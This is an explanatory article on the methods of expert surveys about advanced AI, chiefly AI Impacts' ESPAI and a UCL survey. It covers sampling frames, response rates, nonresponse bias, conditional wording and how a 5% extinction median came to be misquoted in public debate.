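# Selection, nonresponse and unstated conditions in expert surveys on advanced AI

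## How a survey of AI experts produces a published number

In expert surveys on advanced AI, researchers in the field estimate when machines will match or surpass human workers and how that would turn out for humanity. The best-known result is that the median AI researcher gives a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something as bad. It comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, still used the 2023 figure as the expert benchmark for a lecture audience's opinions.

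A median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size, so the claim means that half of AI researchers would say 5% or less and half would say 5% or more. Nobody has asked all of them, but 1,321 people in 2023 answered the version of the extinction question that Kestin and Soares borrowed. The survey team first had to decide who counts as an AI researcher, find addresses, and persuade people to spend about a quarter of an hour on the questions. They then had to decide which answers were usable and how to combine them. People or answers can drop out at any of these steps, and how much the loss matters depends on why it happened.

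### From a list of authors to 2,778 respondents

A survey's target population is the group its estimate is meant to describe, in this case AI researchers. No complete list of AI researchers exists, so a survey team has to work from a sampling frame, which is a list of people it can invite. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the frame for ESPAI 2023, which contained about 21,800 names of people who had published in 2022 at five leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It left out engineers at AI companies who publish nothing and academics whose last paper in these venues came out in 2021. If such people hold different opinions from those on the list, the estimate has coverage error, which is error caused by differences between the frame and the target population.

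The team found email addresses for 20,066 of the names (92%), so about 1,700 authors were never invited. In a pilot, the team offered $50 for taking part to a random 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everybody. The emails described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to keep people from deciding whether to respond based on their opinions. The team sent the main invitations on 15 October 2023, followed up with four reminders, and closed the survey on 24 October. Of the 20,066 emails, 1,607 bounced or failed, which left 18,459 working addresses.

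The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), reports that 3,270 people opened the questionnaire and 492 of them answered nothing. The remaining 2,778 count as respondents because AI Impacts' own summary of the survey, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), defines a response as an answer to at least one question. Of these respondents, 2,650 finished the questionnaire.

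The response rate is the share of eligible invitees who answer, under a stated counting rule. The published rate for ESPAI 2023 is 15% (2,778 out of 18,459). The same data would give 13.8% if bounced addresses were included in the total, and 14.4% if only people who finished counted as having answered. These differences are small, but they can matter when readers compare surveys that use different rules.

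Unit nonresponse is the term for an invited person who answers nothing. ESPAI 2023 had 15,681 such cases among its working addresses, nearly all of them people who never opened the questionnaire. Their silence does no harm if they think like the people who answered. If they do not, the estimate has nonresponse bias, which for an average takes a simple form:

bias = (share who did not answer) × (respondents' average − nonrespondents' average)

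The 1,321 people who answered the extinction question gave an average of 16.2%. If the 85% who did not take part would have averaged 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the average across everyone with a working address would be about 10.9%, and the published average would be more than five percentage points too high. At this response rate, 85% of any difference between the two groups' averages becomes error in the published one. The response rate alone does not show whether the groups differ.

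### Three reasons for a missing answer

The step from 2,778 respondents to 1,321 answers looks like another heavy loss. It is mostly deliberate. To keep the questionnaire short and to compare wordings, AI Impacts used random assignment of questions, under which each respondent sees a randomly chosen part of the whole. The extinction question had three versions, and nobody saw more than one:

- 1,321 people gave a probability that future advances in AI will wipe out humanity or strip it of power in an equally lasting and serious way.
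- 661 people gave a probability for the same outcome arising from human inability to control future advanced AI systems.
- 655 people answered the first version with a limit of 100 years added.

In total, 2,637 of the 2,778 respondents gave a usable answer to some version of the question, and only 141 gave none. The survey assigned the wordings at random, so the 1,321 should resemble the other respondents apart from random variation. A smaller group makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

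Respondents may also choose not to answer, and that choice may be related to their opinions. Item nonresponse occurs when a respondent sees a question but skips it. Attrition occurs when respondents leave partway through a questionnaire or between rounds of a repeated survey. Both were small in ESPAI 2023, where on average 96% of those who saw an opinion question answered it, and 128 respondents left before the end.

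An answer can also be missing because of a filter question, which determines whether a respondent is asked the questions that follow. For example, a questionnaire might ask whether human-level AI will ever exist, then ask for a date only if the answer is yes. The average date then describes only people who expect human-level AI, even if the response rate was high and the team drew the sample carefully.

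A filter restricts who answers a question, while an assumption in the wording restricts what the answer is about. Such an assumption produces a conditional estimate, which is a probability given on the supposition that something else happens. Neither device is a fault in itself, and often there is no other sensible way to ask. The problem is hidden conditioning, which occurs when someone reports the estimate without the assumption or filter it depends on. The 5% figure from ESPAI is an example, as the results below show.

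### From answers to headline results

The surveyors asked about dates in two ways. Some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would be feasible. ESPAI defines this as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The surveyors told this group to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. Other respondents estimated the date of "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

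Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half received the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and filled in the number of years; half received the years and filled in the probabilities. The analysts then fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve suited to waiting times, to each person's three points. This gives a function Fᵢ(t) for respondent i, the probability that the milestone is feasible by year t. The aggregate forecast is the plain average of the curves:

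F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The published "50% year" is the year in which F(t) reaches one half, not the median of the years that individuals named. It may not match any respondent's view. It also combines answers to two forms of the question. For HLMI, people who filled in years put the 50% point 17 years away, while people who filled in probabilities put it 34 years away.

Before averaging the answers, Grace and colleagues discarded replies that were incomplete or not numbers, and replies in which the probability of reaching a milestone by a given date fell as the date got later, which is logically impossible. By their counts, this removed at most 1,356 of 17,793 answers to the date questions, or just under 8%. They kept replies of "never" and coded them as 100 million years.

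The resulting forecast from 1,714 people gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, compared with 50% by 2060 in the 2022 survey. For full automation of labor, the forecast from 774 people gives a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, compared with 50% by 2164 in the 2022 survey. The gap of about 70 years between the 50% dates is surprising because the two milestones sound nearly the same, and the surveyors write that they do not know what accounts for it. ESPAI therefore has no single answer to when researchers expect human-level AI, even within one year's data.

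The 5% figure comes from more than one question. All respondents were asked to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Conditional on that assumption, the median for "extremely bad" across 2,704 answers was 5% and the mean was 9%. The extinction question put to the 1,321 respondents did not include the assumption. Its median was also 5%, but a minority who gave high probabilities pulled its mean up to 16.2%. The version about loss of control had a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%, and the version limited to 100 years had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.

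The familiar sentence omits that the outcome covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, that one of the two questions that yield the number rests on an assumption, and that a third question on nearly the same subject gives a median twice as high. It also omits the range of opinion. On the outcomes question, 68% of respondents thought good results more likely than bad ones, but 38% put at least a 10% chance on extremely bad ones.

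### The main surveys since 2012

ESPAI is the longest-running series of its kind, but other teams have also surveyed AI researchers, choosing their experts in very different ways. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote in 2012 and 2013 to participants of two sets of conferences, members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, summarised in the later ESPAI papers, drew on two of the conferences that ESPAI uses. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) sampled at random from the ESPAI 2023 author list to ask about machine consciousness. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) combined conference authors with personal contacts and AI safety fellows.

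*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest survey, in which a team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 researchers. The team's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), dates the fieldwork to summer 2024. Karanam, a team member, describes respondents from industry, academia and government in over 90 countries. The 4% response rate in the table comes from AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its own methods, which compares the London survey unfavourably with ESPAI.

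| Survey | Fielded | Sampling frame | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Participants of two sets of conferences, Greek AI association, 100 most-cited authors | 549 | 170 | 31% |
| ESPAI 2016 | 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | – | 259 (HLMI question only) | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors of 2018 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
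| ESPAI 2022 | June–Aug. 2022 | Random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors of 2021 | about 4,300 (implied by the rate) | 738 | 17% |
| ESPAI 2023 | Oct. 2023 | Authors of 2022 at six venues | 20,066 (18,459 working addresses) | 2,778 | 15% |
| Dreksler and colleagues | May 2024 | Random draw from the ESPAI 2023 list | 10,550 (9,407 delivered) | 582 | 6% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Summer 2024 | Researchers in industry, academia and government | about 100,000 (implied by the rate) | over 4,000 | 4% |
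| Field | Published 2025 | Mostly NeurIPS authors, plus PhD students, LinkedIn contacts and safety fellows | 1,090 | 111 | 10% |

AI Impacts also ran ESPAI in 2024 but does not seem to have published any results from that round, and people still quote the 2023 figures.

The highest response rate in the table, Müller and Bostrom's 31%, is an average over groups with very different response rates. Of the people from the conferences on artificial general intelligence, 65% replied, compared with 10% of the Greek association. About two-thirds of all the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller, Bostrom or both had organised or hosted. The total also counts people once for each group they belonged to, so it overstates the number of individuals.

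Their results are not directly comparable with ESPAI's either, because they used the term HLMI for a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2040. Seven people ticked "never" for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date, and the averages exclude those replies. They disclose this beside their results, but a writer who quotes only the year leaves a small condition unstated, which is that the figure covers only people who gave a date.

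The survey by Dreksler and colleagues is the closest comparison with ESPAI 2023. They used the same list of authors, offered the same $50, sent a similarly vague invitation and counted anyone who completed at least the first question. Yet only 6% of the people they reached took part, compared with 15% for ESPAI seven months earlier. Their questionnaire was longer, with a median time of 30 minutes against an estimated 16 for ESPAI, the addresses were older, and AI Impacts had already contacted many of the same people. Any of these differences might explain the lower rate, but the published figures do not show which did.

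## The case that the estimates represent AI researchers

Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of ESPAI, argues that opinions about AI had few chances to influence who took part. She makes the case most fully in the *FAQ* on methods that AI Impacts published in October 2025, and most of the data behind it come from the journal paper on the survey. Her central conclusion is that extra participation by researchers who were already worried about AI is a highly implausible explanation for the 5% median.

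### Keeping opinion out of the decision to respond

The survey team emailed every author it could reach who had published at the chosen venues, so nobody had to judge who counted as an expert. Each email contained a private link, which made it hard for respondents to pass the survey on to like-minded colleagues.

Grace and colleagues also tried to give people reasons to take part that were unrelated to their views. They sent an announcement some days ahead, invited questions, discussed concerns with the researchers who wrote back, sent reminders and offered $50, which respondents could take as a charitable donation instead. When Grace (2024) presented the results on an online forum in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano commented that payment leaves less room for selection by opinion if money is a large part of why people take part. He added that it might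 also attract more academics and junior staff.

The invitation was deliberately vague and did not mention risk. But it named some of the organisers, gave their affiliations and linked to earlier ESPAI results, so a curious recipient could have found out more. AI Impacts replies that the linked pages did not mention extinction prominently. The abstract of the 2016 paper covered only timelines, and the web page for the 2022 survey mentioned extinction only some way down.

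The questions themselves could have put off very few people, because only about 3% of the nonrespondents opened the questionnaire. Those who did could see at most three pages before they had to give an answer, and only the third mentioned human extinction.

These precautions protect the estimates of risk better than the estimates of dates. Without knowing that the survey asked about extinction, a researcher could still decline the invitation because they consider forecasts of AI progress a waste of time, or accept it because such forecasts excite them.

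The team also tested new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students, who took the survey while explaining aloud how they understood each question. It registered its analysis plan in advance and kept most questions the same from round to round. These precautions make misreadings less likely and comparisons over time more reliable, but they do not affect who responds.

### Informal trials of logos and payments

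Some recipients might recognise AI Impacts or its partners as part of the AI safety community, the people who work professionally on preventing catastrophes from AI. *FAQ* describes how Grace varied the logos and affiliations on the 2022 invitations. She used combinations of Oxford University, its Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit known for its warnings about AI), AI Impacts, and no organisation at all. Every combination of logos drew responses from 8% or 9% of recipients before reminders raised the overall rate to about 17%. Response rates varied more with the affiliations. They were especially high for Oxford alone and especially low for Oxford with the Future of Humanity Institute, a pattern that AI Impacts attributes to chance.

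Grace writes that this was not a careful experiment. She wanted to raise the response rate, so she sent tiny batches one after another, changed other parts of the invitation at the same time and concentrated on the versions that seemed promising. A difference between two batches could therefore come from the logo, the wording or the date. Random variation in such small batches could also hide a sizeable effect. If, hypothetically, a version went to 100 people and its true response rate was 8.5%, anything from 3 to 14 replies would be unremarkable. There is some reason to expect an effect, since *The influence of web based questionnaire presentation variations on survey cooperation* lists sponsorship among the factors associated with cooperation in traditional surveys.

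Even a larger trial would not have shown whether the logo shifted the estimate, because Grace compared how many people replied, not what they thought. If the logo attracted ten worried researchers and put off ten sceptical ones, the response rate would stay the same but the estimate would change.

The evidence on payment is uneven. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that the team usually offered money in the 2022 survey and settled on $50 for the final round "after some experimentation". In the forum discussion, Grace recalled that a trial of $100 "if anything" lowered the response rate. She gave no figures, and a commenter, lilly, found the result hard to believe and asked whether it was statistically significant.

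In the 2023 pilot, AI Impacts randomly assigned people to paid and unpaid groups of 1,003 each, so the result is good evidence that offering $50 brings in people who otherwise wouldn't have responded. Comparing the two groups' answers would be more useful, since it would show whether these additional people held different opinions. The pilot was poorly suited to that comparison because it lasted only four days before the team extended the offer to the unpaid group, and even a 15% response would have produced only about 150 people in each group.

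The survey's history is a better argument against the influence of recognition of AI Impacts. In 2016 the organization was almost unknown, yet the response rate was somewhat higher than in 2023 and the median probability of extremely bad outcomes was the same 5%. The 2023 survey also expanded from two venues to six, which brought in many researchers who had never been invited before, and the answers again changed little.

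This makes it unlikely that the organisers' growing fame produced the result. It is weaker evidence against a bias present in every round, because the rounds used similar lists and methods. The 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues did find a lower median for extremely bad outcomes, 2%, as Grace and colleagues report. But Zhang's team had changed the definition of HLMI, so the difference may be due to wording rather than to who responded.

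### Respondents with little prior interest in the subject

Grace's most direct argument uses a question about how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Each of the five possible answers came with an example. "A little" meant that the subject had come up in conversation a few times, and "a great deal" meant that it had been "a particular interest of mine". Only 10.3% chose "a great deal".

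AI Impacts treats this 10.3% as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who belong to the AI safety community. Grace thinks such people are probably overrepresented, and a few researchers wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had received an invitation. But a group of this size cannot account for the median. On the question about the long-run outcomes of HLMI, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Even if all of the 10.3% were among the most pessimistic respondents, removing them would leave the median at 5%.

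The second part of the argument is that respondents who had given the subject "very little" or "a little" thought had a median of 5% on the extinction questions, the same as respondents as a whole. Those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" had a median of 9%. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey because of it, or to know who AI Impacts are. If the overall median were 5% because worried researchers were keener to respond, the median should have been lower among those who had thought little about the subject.

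The 10.3% is a narrow measure of interest. The next answer, "a lot", meant having thought enough to hold one's own views, which might also affect the decision to take part. The journal paper counts 1,113 people in the top two categories, about 40% of all respondents. However, some figures in the table that gives this count cannot be right. It has 71% of the more engaged group putting the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10%, while the next table gives the same group a median of 5%. If 71% answered above 10%, the median must also be above 10%. The separate figures for the extinction questions, 5% and 9%, do not have this problem and are better to cite.

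The comparison between engaged and unengaged respondents therefore rules out one cause of bias, the enthusiasm of people who were already worried. It does not rule out selection on other traits that correlate with opinions about AI, such as seniority, type of employer or general optimism about technology. It also does not detect people who stayed away because they find the subject silly. They have probably given it little thought and so would belong to the unengaged group, but the comparison includes only people who responded.

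The argument also weakens the case for treating the estimates as expert judgment, because it relies on the respondents who know the question least well. Christiano interpreted the results as showing that typical researchers have not thought very seriously about AI's impacts, but find a range of bad outcomes plausible on first reaction. That is a legitimate finding about what the field believes, but it carries less weight as a forecast.

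How much selection would it take to change the results? Christiano worked through an example in the discussion under Grace's post. If concerned researchers were k times as likely to respond as unconcerned ones, and they make up a share s of respondents, their share of everyone invited is:

true share = s / [s + k(1 − s)]

About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. If researchers with that view were 3 times as likely to respond as other researchers, the true share would be about 18%. If they were 1.5 times as likely, it would be about 31%. Christiano thought that a factor of 3, or even 2, was implausibly large for a survey presented as being about AI progress. He thought 1.5 was more realistic, because the largest differences in response between demographic groups were about that size, and he noted that the error could go in either direction.

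The median is more sensitive to selection than this example suggests. Of the respondents, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If such researchers were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as the others, their true share would be half, and any larger ratio would put the median below 5%. A selection effect that Christiano considered realistic could therefore lower the median somewhat, but it would not bring it close to zero, because many researchers would still give substantial probabilities.

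### How 15% compares with other surveys

Grace and colleagues defend their response rate mainly with Michael Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 online surveys. The median response rate in that analysis was 26%, but larger mailings tended to get lower rates, and the expected rate for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. ESPAI's 15% is therefore below the overall median but above the rate expected for a survey of its size. They add that low rates are common among specialised groups such as scientists.

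Hamilton's analysis is weak support for this. He wrote it as guidance for industry, not as a study of scientists, and email habits had changed a great deal in the twenty years before ESPAI 2023 went out. The 10% benchmark is particularly doubtful because large mailings are often impersonal and poorly targeted, whereas the ESPAI team wrote to named researchers about their own field and paid them. Size seems to have made little difference to ESPAI's response rate, which was only two points higher in 2022, when AI Impacts wrote to less than a quarter as many people.

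The commenter lilly objected that 26% is much higher than 15%, and that few of the surveys behind the 26% figure are likely to have paid close to $50. She pointed out that some medical journals, including *JAMA*, ask for response rates above 60%. None of the surveys of AI researchers described above would meet that standard, since the highest rate among them is Müller and Bostrom's 31%. But UConn's research methods guide, *Survey Research Response Rates*, gives a range of 2% to 30% for online surveys, which would make 15% unremarkable.

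Comparisons of this kind can rebut the charge that ESPAI's response rate was unusually low, but they don't show that its estimates are unbiased, because a typical response rate still leaves plenty of room for error. Even at Hamilton's median response rate of 26%, the published average would be off by 74% of any difference between respondents and nonrespondents, compared with 85% for ESPAI.

### The belief that nobody in the field is worried

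In *FAQ*, Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and gives two reasons for collecting them anyway. The first is that policy depends on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down, and informed guesses are often better than unacknowledged ones. The second is that people have often assumed or stated that nobody who works in AI is worried about human extinction. If that were true, the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured. AI Impacts argues that the survey disproves this claim.

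This claim requires few assumptions about the survey. Across the three versions of the extinction question, roughly 1,200 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. Even if every researcher who did not respond would have answered zero, those 1,200 would still be about one in fifteen of all the researchers with working addresses. The claim is about what researchers believe, so their forecasts do not have to be correct. It assumes only that a good part of these respondents meant roughly what they wrote, which is a fair assumption even if the way a question asks for probabilities can shift the numbers.

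A claim this modest hardly needs a survey, because prominent AI researchers had already expressed such fears in public, as Grace and colleagues note. But Grace and colleagues also suggest that the concern is "widely held within the AI research community", and whether that is true depends heavily on what the other 85% think. If the respondents are representative, nearly half of AI researchers put the risk at 10% or higher. The share falls to one in fifteen if none of the other 85% do.

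## The case that the estimates mislead

Some critics of ESPAI object that its respondents do not represent AI researchers. Others argue that asking for the probability of human extinction produces much of the concern that the surveyors then report, which would be a fault even if every AI researcher had replied.

### How 81 answers became "half of AI researchers"

Much of the public criticism goes back to a single sentence about the 2022 survey. In August 2022, Grace published the first results in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, including the answers to two extinction questions put to different random groups. The median answer was 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from any advance in AI, and 10% for the same outcome arising from human inability to control AI. Of the 162 people who answered the second question, 81 gave 10% or more.

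By the end of 2022, people were repeating the 10% result as a fact about the whole profession. Sundin collected the best-known examples in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023). Tristan Harris, who campaigns against harmful uses of technology, made the result the main argument of a popular talk. According to his website, half of AI researchers believe there is "a 10% or greater chance that humans will go extinct" because they cannot control AI. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in *Time* that half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in *The New York Times* that more than 700 top academics had answered the question.

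All three versions changed the result. Harris and Tegmark described half of the respondents as half of AI researchers, and both left disempowerment out of the outcome. Tegmark also left out the loss of control, so his sentence describes the broader question, which had a median answer of 5%. Harari's 700 is roughly the number of people who answered any part of the survey.

Omitting "disempowerment" is more serious than it looks. AI Impacts acknowledges that it does not know how much of the stated probability respondents assign to literal extinction. It sees some evidence that the share is low, because several respondents wrote in about other catastrophes, and it accepts that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary if many respondents had something else in mind.

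Sundin objected most strongly to the choice of question. On the 2022 question about the long-run outcomes of HLMI, respondents gave an average probability of 24% to "extremely good" and 14% to "extremely bad". Of the 559 who answered, 110 put at least a 50% chance on an extremely good outcome, while only 50 did so for an extremely bad one. A campaigner with the opposite aim could have used the same survey to claim that researchers expect an extremely good outcome. Sundin also put the extinction question's response rate at 4%, but this point is weaker because AI Impacts had shown that wording to only some of its respondents.

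Sundin also rejected an analogy that often came with the claim, in which half of the engineers who built an aeroplane give it a 10% chance of crashing. He wrote that asking about the dangers of superintelligent AI in 2023 was like asking the Wright brothers about the risks of a jumbo jet. The analogy makes the number seem better supported than it is, since aircraft engineers can draw on tests and crash records. Sundin referred readers to a fact-check of the same claim by the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, who was not convinced by the survey either.

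The 2023 survey had a larger sample, but news coverage of it had similar problems. According to Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, leading AI scientists see a 5% chance of AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity. The article combines the median answer to one question with the scenario from another, whose median was 10%. It also presents the median of a very wide range of answers as an agreed forecast.

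These are faults in the reporting, and the results could have been misquoted even if AI Impacts had done everything right. But "half of AI researchers" is wrong only if the respondents differ from everyone else in the field, and several critics think they do.

### Researchers who declined or regretted taking part

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) quoted researchers who had been invited to take the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. He said that, as in previous years, many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

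Dietterich is a documented case of someone who did not take part because of his opinions. Few nonrespondents opened the questionnaire, so few others can have made that choice after reading the questions. But his remark about previous years suggests that a researcher who already knows the survey could delete the invitation without opening anything, and so would not be counted among those who opened the questionnaire and left.

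Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face (not the Mitchell who wrote the fact-check), also ignored the invitation, but only because she does not usually do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspected that the survey attracts junior people who get less email and people eager to share their opinions. She also objected to the choice of venues, which left out the two main conferences on AI ethics, FAccT and AIES. Researchers who publish there would probably have expressed more concern about present-day harms, though nobody knows what they would have said about extinction.

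The commenter lilly made a similar argument under AI Impacts' forum post on the 2023 results. She expected respondents to be younger, earn less, work more often in universities and know the earlier surveys better than nonrespondents. She also doubted that everyone in such a broad group could be an expert. Christiano replied that the aim was to survey machine-learning researchers, and that nobody had claimed they had special knowledge of risk.

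Grace asked lilly how she knew that many researchers were unconcerned, and why that source would be less biased than the survey. Lilly cited conversations with two computer science professors, one of whom had said that the results did not match the views of friends and colleagues. Christiano's impressions of academic opinion agreed with the survey. Neither side's personal contacts are a good substitute for a sample. But the response rate leaves open whether many researchers are unconcerned, and lilly's argument did not need more than that.

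She also admitted citing such results, and saw some rhetorical value in them because readers rarely check references. Christiano called it dishonest to cite work one thinks provides no evidence. Their exchange helps explain how the "half" claim spread so widely among people who had reason to doubt it.

### Funding and affiliation

AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both support effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Scientific American reported that some researchers suspect this connection influenced the survey questions. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement's campaigns on AI, said people were increasingly reconsidering whether effective altruism should "set the agenda for the AI industry" and its regulation.

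Grace told the magazine that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people think. In the later *FAQ*, AI Impacts responds to the suspicion that it wants to please its funders by saying that money for such work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to court anyone. Much of the survey's funding also went to respondents, and Grace thinks it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing nonresponse bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it.

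That is a good answer to a charge of corruption, but the objection does not depend on corruption. People who already worry about extinction are more likely to run a survey that asks about it, and funders who share the worry are more likely to pay for one. Even if everyone involved is honest, their questionnaire will give extinction more attention than another team's would.

The same is true of the survey from University College London (UCL), which critics of ESPAI often prefer. The record for *Visions, values, voices* lists funding from the UK's Responsible AI programme, under the Public Voices in AI project. The team asked researchers about responsibility and the role of the public, and supported more public dialogue. In both cases, the funding helps explain the choice of questions but does not show that the answers are wrong. Finding out how much that choice matters requires comparing the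 answers to different questions.

### Whether the questions create the concern

Dietterich objected mainly to the wording. In some ESPAI questions, respondents must assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to these questions could support an alarming conclusion. In his view, the survey is about how much to worry, but policymakers need a careful analysis of each risk. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part because the questions invited speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen.

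The survey's own data partly support this complaint. Extinction through loss of control is only one kind of extinction from AI, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI in general. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high in 2022. AI Impacts suggested that this might be chance, since different people had answered the two versions of the question and the medians were close to the divide between 5% and 10%. The 2023 survey produced the same medians from far larger groups, which makes chance a less convincing explanation. A more likely one is that naming a cause makes an outcome easier to imagine. If so, adding the mechanism that van Erven said was missing can raise the estimates.

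A researcher who has never considered the chance of extinction must still give a number. That number might reflect a worry the researcher already had, or one that the question created. One way to find out is to ask about AI without mentioning extinction.

### What researchers named without a prompt

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL surveyed researchers they found through arXiv, a repository where scientists post papers, often before publication. They took 43,325 articles posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories (artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language). These articles had 165,226 authors. The team wrote to a random 99,516 of them, sent two reminders and offered no payment. This sampling frame is broader than ESPAI's because it includes people who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists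 who study it.

From 20 June to 22 July, 7,595 people started the questionnaire and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed 4,260 of the finished responses. Of the people who gave them, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, 71% had a doctorate and 81% were men. The questionnaire was available only in English.

The response rate depends heavily on the counting rule. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started. AI Impacts gives 4%, which matches the number of questionnaires in the final analysis. Its comparison with ESPAI's 15% therefore sets a strict count against a generous one. The table applies the same rules to both surveys, as a share of all invitations sent:

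| People counted | UCL survey, 2024 | ESPAI 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened or started the questionnaire | 7.6% | 16.3% |
| Finished it | 5.3% | 13.2% |
| Included as respondents | 4.3% | 13.8% |

Under the first two rules, ESPAI's rate is a little over twice as high, while in AI Impacts' version it is almost four times as high. ESPAI's payments may explain much of the remaining gap.

AI Impacts made three further criticisms in October 2025, when only the team's first report was available. It called the choice of survey population opaque, noted that about 20% of completed questionnaires were missing from the analysis, and found no reported effort to reduce or measure nonresponse bias. The 2026 paper addresses the first criticism by describing the sampling frame in detail. It also explains that the team kept only completed questionnaires from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form, but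 not why 1,058 finished questionnaires did not meet that condition. The third criticism largely stands. The team sent reminders and assumes some self-selection, but it reports no comparison between respondents and nonrespondents.

Critics of ESPAI quote a result from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which drew 3,718 written answers. A researcher sorted a tenth of them into draft categories, which the team discussed and revised before coding the rest by hand. The final scheme had 51 categories, and each answer could belong to up to three. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, which the team defined as fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, accounted for 3.4%.

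Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (2025), calls the 3% figure a clear corrective to media hype, but adds that it "doesn't tell the full story". She was the main coder, and she acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories. A further 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will act in line with human values and stay under human direction. Others were coded as advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%), although ESPAI's extinction question explicitly includes disempowerment. Together with existential risk, these categories add up to 12% if no answer fell into two of them. That is an upper limit, since some answers probably did overlap and not all of them were about catastrophe. Even 12% would be a minority, but the difference shows how much the 3% depends on how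 the coders defined the categories.

### Why 3% and 5% can both be right

The UCL team also asked respondents to tick possible harms on a list. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 77% ticked misinformation, while only about 9% had named it as their greatest worry in the open question. That question allowed one worry per person, so even a concern that nearly everyone shares can get a small percentage.

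The same effect applies to extinction. Suppose a researcher believes AI will almost certainly spread misinformation over the next few years and has a 5% chance of ending humanity later. She might well name misinformation as her main worry because it is nearer and more certain. She would then be among the 97% in London and give the median answer in ESPAI, without contradicting herself. If every researcher thought as she does, none would name existential risk in answer to the open question, and the ESPAI median would still be 5%.

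An unprompted answer shows what people think of first, while a prompted probability shows how likely they judge an event to be when asked about it. One can't be inferred from the other. The 3% does not mean that 97% dismiss the risk, and the 5% does not mean that extinction is AI researchers' main worry. AI Impacts itself says that researchers commonly seem more concerned about other issues.

O'Donovan and colleagues argue against asking for probabilities at all. They say that ESPAI treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, even though the evidence about a new technology is uncertain and contested, and that a single number hides the variety of opinion that is normal in science. They also cite research in the sociology of technology predicting that the people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than people one step removed. They would rather ask researchers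 about their own field and let them define the risks themselves.

They add that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate, which is hard to deny. When an Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed the estimates of Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive as context. A survey of thousands is a useful counterweight to such a list, however its questions are worded.

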